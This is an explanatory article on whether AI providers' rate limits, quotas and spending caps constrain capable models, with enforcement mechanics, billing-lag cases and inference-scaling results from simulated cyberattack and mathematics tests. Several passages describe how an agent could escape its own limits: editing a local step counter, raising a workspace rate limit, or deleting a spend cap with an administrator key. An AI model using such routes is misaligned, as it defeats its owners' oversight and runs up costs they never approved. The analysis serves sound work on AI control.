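# Usage limits and subscription controls as constraints on capable AI systems

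## Usage limits, subscription tiers and what they might constrain

Companies that run AI systems limit how much each customer may use them. Depending on the service, the limit may apply to requests per minute, work per week or spending per month. Once a customer reaches it, the company refuses further requests or charges extra. These limits exist mostly to ration scarce computing power. But because they apply to every request to a hosted model, they might also limit the harm a capable AI system could help a person do, or the damage it could do itself while carrying out a task. Whether they do depends on how the limits work and which person or system reaches them.

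### The parties, and one request from login to bill

The operator is the organisation that runs an AI service and sets its limits. Some operators are also providers, meaning they serve the model from servers they own or rent. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, is both. Other operators build on somebody else's model, such as a software firm that sells a contract-checking tool which passes each document to Claude. The customer holds the account and pays. Some services also involve an agent, which is a model running in a loop with tools so that it can edit files, run programs or search the web as well as produce text. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is an agent.

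Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to repair a failing test. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual course of such a request. The programmer signs in, and the service issues a credential that her program sends with each request to the provider's servers. The servers check that the credential is valid, find the account behind it, and look up what that account may use and whether it has reached its limits. Only after these checks, the request goes to the trained model, which runs to produce output, a step called inference. The provider returns the answer, whole or piece by piece, and records the usage against the account's allowance or bill. A business that calls the model from its own software sends an API key instead of logging in. The key is a secret string that identifies the account or project to charge.

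An agent repeats most of this sequence at every step. Reading the test, editing the file and running the test again might take three requests or thirty, and all of them count against the programmer's account, although she typed only one sentence. The check establishes which account to charge, but not who is at the keyboard or whether anyone is.

### Four kinds of limit

Providers measure text in tokens, each about as long as a short word or part of one. A rate limit caps the requests or tokens a customer can use over a short period, such as a minute. In Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the lowest standard allowance for the model Claude Opus 5.5 is 4,000 requests and 2 million input tokens a minute for a whole organisation. A customer that exceeds this allowance gets an error, waits some seconds and tries again.

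A quota caps total use over a longer period. Anthropic sets two for most paying subscribers, one covering the five hours after the subscriber's first message and the other covering a week. Use of the chat service, the desktop program and Claude Code counts towards both. Neither quota equals a fixed number of messages, because a long conversation with a large model at a high effort setting uses it up much faster than a short one.

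A spending cap limits usage by the amount of money spent. Anthropic has standard tiers for customers who use its API, the interface through which software calls the model. An organisation on the first tier, Start, can spend $500 in a calendar month. After that, its requests fail until the next month begins, unless Anthropic moves it to a higher tier.

A subscription tier is a level of service that sets an account's limits, models and features. Anthropic's *What is the Pro plan* lists the basic paid plan for individuals at $20 a month in the United States, with API use billed separately. According to Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?*, the next plan up costs $100 and allows five times as much use, both per five hours and per week. It also gives earlier access to new models and features, and has a separate weekly limit for the model called Fable. According to Anthropic's *How can I get higher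 rate limits on the Claude API?*, Anthropic assigns API tiers automatically based on an organisation's history, and customers cannot move up by making a deposit or purchase.

Companies do not keep these words apart. Anthropic announced its weekly quotas as "rate limits" and now calls them "usage limits".

### Why providers limit use

A chip working on one customer's request has less room for everybody else's. Providers set rate limits so that they have the capacity to respond to incoming prompts, as VentureBeat explained in its coverage of Anthropic's weekly limits. Subscription tiers let providers charge heavy users for the computing they need without making light users pay for it.

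Cost is a related reason, and it matters most for subscriptions, because the price is flat while the cost of running the model varies with use. Neowin's *Claude Code gets throttled as Anthropic rolls out fresh usage caps* mentions one customer who reportedly consumed tens of thousands of dollars' worth of model use on a $200 subscription. A few such accounts can cancel out the profit from many ordinary ones. They also use capacity that other subscribers have paid for, which raises a question of fairness.

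The purposes Anthropic gives for its API usage limits include managing capacity, distributing resources fairly, saving customers from spending more than they meant to and preventing misuse. The most specific measure it connects with preventing misuse is a low starting limit for new organisations, which it describes as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse. This limit need not be a safety measure, because a provider worried about stolen payment cards has good reason to start new customers on a small allowance, whatever they intend to ask the model.

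### Anthropic's weekly limits

Until the summer of 2025, Claude subscribers had only the five-hour quota. On 28 July, Anthropic announced that from 28 August it would add two weekly caps, one on use of all models together and another on Opus 4 alone (The Decoder, *Anthropic will set new weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers starting August*). Stark (2025), in *Anthropic adds weekly limits to Claude, cites abuses*, reprinted the email that subscribers received. Anthropic expected the change to affect fewer than 5% of users. It said that some subscribers were breaking its rules by sharing accounts or reselling access, and that others were running Claude around the clock in the background. It said all of this was straining capacity for everyone. Subscribers who used up the week's allowance could buy more at API prices.

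Adding a weekly cap to a five-hour one mainly constrains agents and accounts that several people share, which is presumably its purpose. A week holds 33 complete five-hour windows. Someone who works office hours uses eight or ten of them, while a program left running can use them all.

Anthropic justified the weekly limits partly by citing round-the-clock use, but its largest individual plan still left room for such use if the subscriber chose the cheaper model, Sonnet 4. Anthropic told subscribers on that plan, then called Max 20x, that most of them could expect 240 to 480 hours a week of Sonnet 4, its mid-range model, and 24 to 40 hours of Opus 4. Since a week has 168 hours, a subscriber within that range could run one Sonnet 4 agent continuously and have at least 72 hours left for a second. The estimate was no guarantee, as Anthropic warned that people with large codebases or several agents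 running in parallel would reach the limits sooner.

Many developers objected. VentureBeat found paying users who thought Anthropic was punishing many users for the conduct of a few, and noted that the caps could hamper people who experiment with long-running agents. Other users were more forgiving and doubted the company had much choice.

In 2026 Anthropic changed its limits repeatedly, mostly upwards. For two weeks in March it doubled the allowance outside weekday peak hours and did not count the extra usage towards the weekly total, according to its *Claude March 2026 usage promotion*. It also cut the five-hour allowance during peak hours to cope with demand. TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours* reports that subscribers learned of the cut from an engineer's post on X.

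In May Anthropic took over all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia processors. In *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, the company said this and other supply deals had allowed it to double Claude Code's five-hour limits on paid plans, end the peak-hour reduction in Claude Code for Pro and Max subscribers, and raise the API rate limits for its Opus models. Shrivastava's *Anthropic hikes Claude usage limits for paid users post SpaceX compute deal* reports that the API limit for the lowest tier rose from 30,000 to 500,000 input tokens a minute.

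From 13 May, a promotion gave subscribers 50% more weekly use of Claude Code. Anthropic extended it four times, by Notebookcheck's count. The end date was 19 July in Anthropic's *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion* and 31 August in its *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*. Saini (2026) reported in *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans* that a permanent increase would replace the promotion on 14 September. Weekly limits would then be 25% higher than before the promotion, but a sixth lower than during it.

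The latest change dates from the end of October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic cambia el nombre de sus planes Claude Max 5x y 20x* (2026), Anthropic renamed the $100 plan Max and the $200 plan Ultra, and dropped the five-hour limit for verified Ultra accounts. Newer accounts keep the limit until they pass verification, which Anthropic says is meant to prevent fraud and abuse. The weekly limits did not change, and Ultra's is ten times Pro's.

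Anthropic loosened these quotas when more chips arrived, and its explanations were about demand and supply. If it had set them to contain what Claude can do, one would expect them to tighten, or at least stay the same, as stronger models came out. Only the October change made a looser limit depend on something about the account holder. This means that nobody chose the level of the limits with danger in mind, but it doesn't settle whether they restrain anything dangerous, since a limit adopted to save chips still blocks the requests above it.

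### The person and the agent

Whether a usage limit can constrain a person using a capable system is a separate question from whether it can constrain the system itself when it acts as an agent.

A person who reaches a limit has many ways to carry on. Stark, a harmless example, moves to ChatGPT and then to Gemini when Claude cuts him off. As a last resort, he has small open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published, on his own server, where no provider's quota applies. The limit still hindered him, because he found Claude the best of them at writing shell scripts, and his coding stopped while he waited. So a limit at one provider restrains a person roughly to the extent that its model is better than the alternatives available to them, and only while they are unwilling to wait, pay or open another account.

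The simplest way past a usage limit is to pay. Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* describes an option that lets subscribers continue at API prices after they use up their plan's allowance. They can set a monthly maximum or choose "unlimited", and can have the system buy more credit automatically when the balance runs low. With spending set to "unlimited" and automatic purchases on, reaching the quota changes the price of further use but does not stop it.

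The same settings affect an agent differently. If its owner has switched on automatic purchases, an agent working overnight uses up the weekly allowance and keeps going without anyone deciding at that point whether it should. If the owner has not, the agent's requests fail and it stops, unless it can find another source of inference. Whether it can depends on its access to other keys on the same machine, a browser, a means of payment or the settings page. An agent has no wallet or second laptop of its own, so its owner could in principle close all these routes, which nobody can do to a member of the public.

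### Soft and hard restrictions

A soft restriction sets a rule for an account or program but leaves in place the means of exceeding it. A hard restriction removes the means, for instance by taking away the network connection, credentials or computing power. Most real limits fall between the two. Where a limit falls depends on what the operator counts, whose use it counts, where the check runs and who can change the limit.

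The limits in the table are all Anthropic's, and the company checks all of them on its own side.

| Limit | What Anthropic counts | Whose use it counts | Who can change the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| API rate limit | Requests and tokens per minute | The organisation's | Anthropic; the customer can set lower limits for parts of its organisation |
| Weekly quota | Use of all Claude products, which varies with model, length and effort | The account's | Anthropic, at its discretion; the subscriber can buy a higher tier |
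| Monthly cap of an API tier | Dollars | The organisation's | Anthropic; the customer can set a lower cap |
| Cap on usage credits | Dollars beyond the plan's allowance | The account's | The subscriber, who can remove it |

What Anthropic counts is always an amount. A thousand tokens of love poetry and a thousand tokens of malicious code draw on the same allowance, so a limit of this sort can prevent a harm only if the harm takes a lot of tokens. (Providers also screen what people ask for, but that is a different control.)

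The effect of a usage limit depends on whose use the operator counts, because accounts do not correspond one-to-one with people. Several people can share an account, one person can hold several accounts, and a dozen agents can use a single API key. A per-account limit constrains a person only to the extent that a second account is difficult to get.

Where a usage limit is checked determines whether the user or the agent can tamper with it. A subscriber cannot edit the counter on Anthropic's servers. But if a developer runs an agent on the same computer as the program that halts it after 200 steps, an agent with permission to edit files there may be able to change that number. The second limit is much easier to tamper with, even though both look the same in a settings menu.

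Some of the table's entries on who can change a limit would be strange for a safety measure. Heavier use of the API tends to lead to higher limits. Anthropic moves organisations to higher tiers as they build up a history, and it accepts requests for higher limits once a customer is using half of its current ones. Customers can also use a program to read and set the rate limits of their own workspaces, which are divisions of an organisation's account. An agent with the right credentials could therefore raise the limit on the workspace it runs in, though the organisation's overall limit would still apply.

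The same limit can be soft for a person and nearly hard for an agent, depending on their situation. A person who reaches the $500 monthly cap can sign up with another provider that afternoon. An agent on a sealed machine, with one key and no route to any other service, can't get any more inference once the money is gone. The cap is nearly hard in that case mostly because the machine is sealed. If the owner gives the agent a browser and a company payment card, the cap becomes soft again.

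## How usage is counted and a limit enforced

To enforce a usage limit, a provider keeps a running count of each customer's usage and checks it against the limit before running the model. The count is usually a little out of date, because the provider doesn't know exactly how much a request will use until the model has finished answering. The more out of date the count is, the further a customer can exceed the limit.

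### From the key to the counter

When a company's agent sends a request to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, the API key identifies an organisation and a project within that organisation. According to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors*, the limits apply to the organisation and the project, not to individual users.

The server then checks the request against the account's limits, of which there are usually several. Anthropic counts requests, input tokens and output tokens separately, and sets separate limits on each for most of its current models. The customer may have set lower limits for one workspace, and there is normally a monthly spending cap. A request has to stay within all of these limits. OpenAI's *Rate limits* gives the example of a customer allowed 20 requests and 150,000 tokens a minute, who has to stop after 20 very short requests even though nearly all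 the tokens are unused.

Limits on tokens are harder to enforce than limits on requests because the server has to decide whether to accept a request before it knows how long the answer will be. Anthropic estimates the input tokens when a request arrives, corrects the estimate while the request is processed, and counts output tokens as the model produces them. OpenAI counts in advance, using either the longest answer the customer has allowed or an estimate based on the length of the request, whichever is larger. A customer that allows long answers but gets short ones therefore has more tokens counted against its rate limit than it uses.

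If the request fits within the limit, the server passes it to the model. Otherwise, it returns error 429, the web's standard code for too many requests, often with the number of seconds to wait. OpenAI's software libraries wait and retry automatically, so an agent can hit a rate limit many times in a night and lose only time. Resending without a pause doesn't help, because OpenAI counts failed requests toward the limit too.

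Anthropic also returns a 429 error when an organisation reaches its tier's monthly spending cap, but gives no waiting time because retrying won't help. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* lists separate codes for a limit that OpenAI assigned, a cap the customer set on its organisation or on one project, and an empty prepaid balance. A program can use these codes to determine whether to wait or to stop and ask its owner.

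Finally, the server records what the request used. Counting the tokens is quick, but billing for them can take a day, and some spending controls rely on the billing data.

### The token bucket

Anthropic's rate limits use a method called the token bucket. The tokens here are permits, each of which may stand for a token of text or a whole request. The bucket holds at most B permits and refills at a steady rate r until it is full. Each request takes out the permits it needs, and the server refuses it if there are too few. Over any time t, a customer can use at most B + rt permits, because the bucket starts with at most B and gains at most rt.

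With a limit of 60 requests a minute, r is one request per second. According to *Claude rate limits*, a guide by the software vendor Morph, Anthropic's buckets hold one minute's allowance, so B is 60. A customer that has been idle can send 60 requests at once and 60 more over the next minute. In a day it can send 60 + 86,400 = 86,460 requests. Anthropic warns that it might enforce such a limit as one request per second, which would mean a much smaller bucket and no large bursts but would hardly change the daily total.

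A fixed window is simpler. The server counts use within each clock minute and starts again from zero when the next minute begins. Its weakness is that a customer can use one full allowance in the last second of a minute and another in the first second of the next. A sliding window prevents this by adding up use over the previous sixty seconds whenever a request arrives, but the server has to store the time of each recent request. The table compares the methods for an allowance of L per minute.

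| Method | What the server stores | Most use in a single burst | Most use over n minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | One count and the time of the last reset | 2L, around a reset | (n + 1)L |
| Sliding window | The time and size of each recent request | L | nL |
| Token bucket with B = L | The bucket's contents and the time of the last update | L | (n + 1)L |

Over the 1,440 minutes of a day, the methods differ by at most one minute's allowance, or about 0.07%. The choice between them affects how bursty the traffic can be, but barely affects how much work a customer can get done, which depends on the refill rate.

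The reset time matters more when the window is long. Anthropic's monthly spending caps reset at midnight UTC on the first of each month, so an organisation with a $500 cap can spend $500 on 31 January and another $500 the next day.

Providers also limit how fast use can grow. Each minute, Anthropic lets an organisation go one step above its recent peak for a model, until it reaches the ordinary rate limit. OpenAI advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to grow by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, traffic passes 10 million tokens a minute after six increases, which take an hour and a half. This slows a sudden surge, such as thousands of agents starting together, but it doesn't lower the rate the agents can eventually sustain.

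### What the published limits add up to

A limit that looks small per minute can allow heavy use over the 1,440 minutes in a day. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they run, lists Anthropic's Tier 1 limits as 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute. That allows 72,000 requests and 43.2 million input tokens a day, not counting the bucket's initial contents. Tier 4 allows up to 10 million input tokens a minute, or 14.4 billion a day.

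The paper came out in September, but these figures come from documentation that Ansari saved on 22 May 2026. Anthropic has since replaced the numbered tiers with Start, Build and Scale, and new organisations may begin below them on an Evaluation tier. The current rows in the table are for Claude Opus 5.5.

| Tier | Input tokens a minute | Requests a day | Input tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 (May 2026) | 30,000 | 72,000 | 43.2 million |
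| Tier 4 (May 2026) | up to 10 million | 5.76 million | up to 14.4 billion |
| Start (current) | 2 million | 5.76 million | 2.88 billion |
| Build (current) | 5 million | 14.4 million | 7.2 billion |
| Scale (current) | 10 million | 18.72 million | 14.4 billion |

The highest token allowance is the same as in May, while the lowest standard one is about 67 times what Ansari found. Ansari sees rate limits as a possible tool for regulators, since changing a quota changes how much inference a customer can run without anyone installing new equipment. That seems right, but for now the company controls the quotas.

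The practical ceiling on input is higher still, because Anthropic doesn't count tokens it reads from its cache, a store of recently processed text. An agent typically resends most of its conversation at every step, so much of its input can come from the cache. In Anthropic's example, a customer allowed 2 million tokens a minute can process 10 million if 80% of its input is cached. The allowances for different models also add up, so an organisation on Start that used every model in Anthropic's list at the full rate could send 17 million uncached tokens a minute.

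Most customers would run out of money in much less than a day at these rates. At an illustrative price of $5 per million input tokens, ignoring output, the Start tier's monthly cap of $500 buys 100 million tokens, which a customer can use in 50 minutes at the rate limit. The Scale tier's cap of $200,000 buys 40 billion, enough for less than three days. The spending cap therefore limits how much a customer working at full speed can do in a month, while the rate limit only affects how soon it reaches that cap. Organisations on Anthropic's Custom tier have no monthly cap unless they arrange one.

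### Moving up a tier

Customers get higher usage limits largely by paying more. Under OpenAI's published limits, an organisation that has paid $5 can use up to $100 worth of the API a month, and one that has paid $250 can use up to $5,000 worth. Once an organisation has paid $1,000, its monthly limit is $200,000, forty times the limit at $250.

Google has developers prepay to enter the paid tiers for its Gemini models, then promotes them according to their total spending and the age of their account. In March 2026, Google made promotion automatic and lowered the spending required (Stephen and Babar, 2026, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*). Anthropic used to promote organisations automatically when their usage passed certain thresholds, according to its *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API*. Its current scheme considers usage history and "account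 standing".

Account standing may reflect a customer's conduct. The other criteria measure only money, use and time, so a patient customer with a valid payment card can meet them regardless of what they want the model for. These criteria do slow a new account's access to a large allowance, which gives some protection against a person who needs one today.

### Late counting and late bills

Databricks, a data company, lets its customers set rate limits on the models their staff and programs use. According to Databricks' *Apply rate limits to model and MCP services*, the system records usage only after sending the response, and it doesn't check simultaneous requests ahead of time. If fifty agents send a request at the same moment and the allowance has room for one, all fifty can go through. The system refuses later requests until capacity recovers. Databricks also enforces the limit separately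 on each running copy of the service, which lets short bursts slightly exceed the limit, though the average settles at the configured rate over a longer period.

An overshoot of this kind does little harm to a rate limit, because later refusals make up for it, but refusals can't recover money already spent beyond a spending cap. If an account spends s dollars a minute and its cap takes effect d minutes late, it can overspend by s × d. At the illustrative price of $5 per million input tokens, an agent system that sends 2 million a minute costs $10 a minute, so it can overspend by $100 if the delay is ten minutes and by $14,400 if it is a day.

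Delays can range from minutes to a day. Stephen and Babar put the lag on Gemini project caps at about ten minutes, and customers pay for whatever they use in the meantime. OpenAI's *Spend limits* gives no figure but says that enforcement "is not instantaneous" and that spending can slightly exceed the cap. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* reports that billing data on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, can be 24 hours old, and that AWS Budgets, the tool customers use to act on overspending, relies on that data. AWS's log of actions shows a model call or a newly rented server within minutes. An alarm based on the log can therefore go off while an agent is still renting servers, but one based on billing data may not go off until the next day.

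Actual costs can take more than a day to appear, so for most of the services it lets customers cap, Google Cloud enforces the cap on an estimate based on list prices. Enforcement still lags behind use, and the customer pays for any overrun, so Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* advises customers to set the cap slightly below their absolute limit. Requests already under way when the cap takes effect also run to completion, and the customer pays for them.

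### Caps that only warn, and costs they leave out

Some controls that look like caps only send a message. OpenAI offers both a spend alert, which notifies the customer while traffic continues, and a hard limit, which makes requests fail. The difference is easy to miss, partly because OpenAI has changed what its settings do. The programmer Willison (2024) welcomed a new monthly cap that, according to OpenAI's interface, would reject a project's requests once the project exceeded it. He thought he could finally put an experimental demo online without risking bankruptcy if it became popular.

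A later version of the interface described the monthly budget as a "soft" threshold and said that requests would continue beyond it, according to text quoted in the forum thread *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*. In another thread, *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, one customer reported spending $1,800 on a project with a $1,000 cap. Other users disagreed about whether the caps had stopped working that week or long before, and nobody from OpenAI settled the question in the thread. *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents* (Baker, 2026) reports that OpenAI removed its hard caps earlier in 2026 and restored them on 22 July. A developer who set a budget and didn't check it again could have lost the protection without changing any settings.

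A cap can also work as described but cover only part of the cost. Each of Google Cloud's spend caps applies to one project and one service, and customers can choose from only four services, including the Gemini API. When a cap takes effect, rented computers and storage keep running and adding charges. Anthropic's spending limit for an organisation's default workspace may miss some use in that workspace, including sessions of Anthropic's hosted agents, although the limit for the whole organisation covers that use.

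This matters most for agents that can rent equipment. In the most detailed case InfoQ describes, nearly all of the damage was a server bill, which a limit on model calls would not have counted. Such a limit could even increase the bill, because an agent that runs out of inference can't shut down the servers it has started, and the charges continue until a person or another program stops them.

### The Cursor budget flaw

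In December 2025, the security company OX Security found a more basic weakness in Cursor, an AI coding tool. Ordinary team members could change the whole team's spending limit. OX Security's *Two Clicks to $1M* describes how a new developer at the company used up its monthly Cursor budget within hours, then discovered that he could raise the limit to more than $1 million, though he was not an administrator. No administrator had to approve the change, and none was notified. OX Security also showed that an outsider could achieve the same result through a team member.

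OX Security informed Cursor on 3 December and had received no reply when it published its findings. Cursor has since fixed the problem for some customers. On its current subscription, only a team's administrators can change the limit, according to Cursor's *Spend limits*. On its older Teams and Enterprise plans, any member can still change the team's limit unless an administrator has switched on a setting that prevents it. That setting already existed when OX Security reported the flaw and advised customers to use it.

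OX Security also criticised Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for running AI models, for having no spending cap by default. In ITPro's *Developer accidentally spends company's entire Cursor budget in one sitting*, AWS said that this was not a security issue and that customers could control spending with service quotas and AWS Budgets. The quotas limit the rate of use, but AWS Budgets works from billing data that may be a day old, so AWS's answer meets only part of the criticism.

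### What makes a cap firm

The most direct remedy for late counting is to reserve the cost of a request before running it. The server calculates the request's maximum cost from the input length and the longest answer allowed. It deducts that amount from the balance, runs the model and refunds the unused part. The server has to check the balance and deduct from it in a single step on one shared counter, or two requests could reserve the same money.

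Suppose an account has $10 left and a hundred requests arrive together. Each will probably cost 20 cents but could cost up to $1. A server that checks the balance first and records costs afterwards admits all hundred, which will probably cost $20 and could cost $100. A server that reserves the maximum for each request admits only ten. Those cost about $2, and once they finish, about $8 is available for more. Reserving the maximum always keeps spending within the cap, but it adds some delay and refuses some requests needlessly, which is presumably why companies that want fast responses tolerate a small overshoot instead. OpenAI does something close to this kind of reservation when it counts the longest permitted answer towards its rate limit, though that limit applies to tokens per minute, not money.

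Prepayment limits the loss by requiring customers to pay in advance. OX Security praised Anthropic and OpenAI for this, because requests stop when the balance reaches zero. Customers on a Team plan likewise have to buy credits before Anthropic lets Claude respond in the team's chat channels. Automatic top-ups remove the protection unless a separate cap limits them, and the protection also depends on the balance being up to date. In *[CRITICAL BILLING BUG] $563.88 debt accrued on a $5 Prepaid Account* (2026), an OpenAI customer claimed that a $5 balance fell more than $560 below zero while an agent was working. The claim is unverified, but late accounting could produce this result.

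Separate caps for each key or agent keep one runaway program from using everyone's budget. OpenAI lets customers cap a project, and Mistral's *Usage limits* describes a monthly cap for each workspace. Cloudflare, which runs a gateway between companies and the models they use, lets a customer give each agent a named identity and its own budget, so a fault in one agent can use up only that agent's budget rather than a whole project's.

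Providers differ in how they combine limits that apply to the same user. Anthropic always enforces an organisation's limit, even if the limits of its workspaces add up to more. Cursor, on its Enterprise plans, applies the highest of a user's limits, so if an administrator adds a strict limit, the user may still be able to spend up to an older, looser one.

Finally, the program a cap is meant to restrain must not be able to change the cap or the count. On ChatGPT Enterprise, only workspace owners, not administrators, can set usage limits, according to OpenAI's *Setting usage limits for custom roles in ChatGPT Enterprise*. On the API, however, a single request with an administrator's key deletes the organisation's hard limit, according to OpenAI's *Spend Limit*. An agent that can read the key can therefore remove its own cap. The ceiling that OpenAI assigns to the organisation's tier remains,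 but for an established customer it may be $200,000 a month.

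## How much a capable system can do within a quota

A quota limits what a system can do only if the task needs more than the quota allows. An agent that can finish a job with 2 million tokens will finish it whether its owner has 3 million or 300 million left for the week. The effect of a quota depends on how many tokens different tasks take, and on how quickly an agent's chance of success falls when it gets fewer tokens than it could use.

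### How extra tokens raise success

A trained model usually does better on a hard task if it uses more computation, which researchers call inference scaling. The model can reason for longer before it answers. An agent can keep working for longer, with time to test what it has made and correct its mistakes. A user can also start the same task many times and keep an attempt that works.

Ansari points out that laws which single out powerful models by their training computation do not account for computation used at inference. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, but has no threshold for inference. A usage quota does apply to inference, which is one reason to ask what it can restrain.

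Repeated attempts are the easiest case to calculate. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

because (1 − p)^k is the chance that they all fail. With p = 1%, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 give 95%. If each attempt uses 500,000 tokens, a quota of 50 million pays for the 100 attempts. Halving the quota leaves 50 attempts and a 39% chance.

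Real attempts are often not independent, mainly because some problems suit a model better than others. Suppose a model always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is 1%, as before, but 100 attempts at a randomly chosen problem still have only a 1% chance of solving it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, saw something similar on its FrontierMath problems when GPT-5 was current. Its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reports that 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run had solved. Sixteen runs of ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the comparison with web search, solved 14 that no other system had, so a new tool helped much more than further repetition.

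Repetition also requires some way to recognise the successful attempt. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models and found that the gains from parallel attempts were limited because a model could produce a right answer and then fail to choose it. A programmer with a good test suite doesn't have this problem, and neither does an attacker who can see whether a break-in worked. But an attacker's failed attempts may alert the defenders and make the next attempt less likely to succeed.

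### Simulated attacks at different budgets

The most detailed measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI gave agents up to 50 million tokens per hacking exercise. Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let agents solve an additional 8% or so of the tasks. The average run at the 50 million limit cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

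On a logarithmic curve, even a large cut in the budget lowers the average success rate only a little. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. The gain is 25 percentage points over about 4.6 doublings, or between five and six points per doubling. An operator who halved the 50-million-token budget would halve every honest customer's allowance and lower the success rate on these tasks from 30% to about 25%.

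A lower token budget cuts off the longest tasks first without affecting the short ones, a difference that the average does not show. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the tokens an agent needed for a task rose with the time a skilled person would take. AISI's rough figures are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the longest hacking task that the best models could complete 80% of the time grew from about 2 hours of human work to about 14. The 14-hour figure is imprecise because, as AISI cautioned in May 2026, its longer estimates rest on only six tasks of eight hours or more.

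AISI tests whether models can complete an attack on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts with 100 million tokens each, and it was still making progress when it reached the limit. AISI saw no model finish with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a lower quota would have prevented the full attack, at least with the models AISI had tested.

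If the true success rate is 30%, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. But ten attempts are too few to establish the rate, which could plausibly lie between about 7% and 65%. The network was also an easy target because it had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system, under the same limit.

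These attempts are cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a 100-million-token run at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 cost an estimated $46 and got about as far as Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight, cost $1.19 but made less progress. AISI gave no price for Mythos Preview. One published estimate was $12,500 per attempt, but Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* explains that this figure applies Anthropic's output price of $125 per million tokens to every token. Input cost $25 per million, and most of an agent's tokens are earlier text that it rereads at a still lower price. The Opus runs averaged 85 cents per million tokens, well below the output price, so a Mythos Preview attempt probably cost a small fraction of $12,500.

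### Open mathematical problems for $300 each

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a test of AI models under a spending limit. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 difficult problems associated with Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Each model got one attempt per problem, with at most $300 of inference and 72 hours of working time, and had to write a proof that a computer could check. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247. Four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

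Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and varying setups. Across all attempts Astra solved five of the problems.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |

Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so the original cap probably did prevent these problems from being solved, although the changes in setup may have helped too. The benchmark run cost about $20,000 and all the attempts together cost over $220,000, so roughly eleven times the spending raised the number of solved problems only from two to five.

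The table also shows that the independence assumption can be badly wrong. Astra succeeded in 14 of the 20 attempts on these five problems and in none of the 172 attempts on the others. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, about 7%, the 14 successes would have been spread over about a dozen problems. Most of the $220,000 was spent finding out which problems Astra could solve. Someone who already knew that problem 74 was one of them could have used Astra to solve it for as little as $47.

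Low prices quoted for impressive results should be read with some care. mtslive's *8/3* reported that an internal OpenAI model had found ten major results in mathematics and computer science for $2,000 in tokens. OpenAI's Noam Brown, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, said that the company had also tried other major problems without success. If the $2,000 covers only the successes, it leaves out the cost of the failed attempts. Brown added that OpenAI had not spent much on each problem and could spend a lot more.

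A failure under a given budget doesn't show that a problem is beyond AI systems in general. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by someone, many of them in an OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Epoch AI complains that AI companies disclose little about how they get such results, so outsiders can't tell what budget those results required.

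### Where more tokens add little

Sometimes an agent stops improving well before it reaches its quota, so tightening or loosening the quota would not change how well it performs.

*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open-weight models with 32 billion parameters on 60 competition mathematics problems, allowing between 500 and 16,000 reasoning tokens per problem. Accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens and then fell. These models are small by current standards, and each produced a single chain of reasoning without being able to run and test programs. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) studied four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four systems kept improving as the budget grew, but past a certain point each tenfold increase in tokens improved the results by less than the one before.

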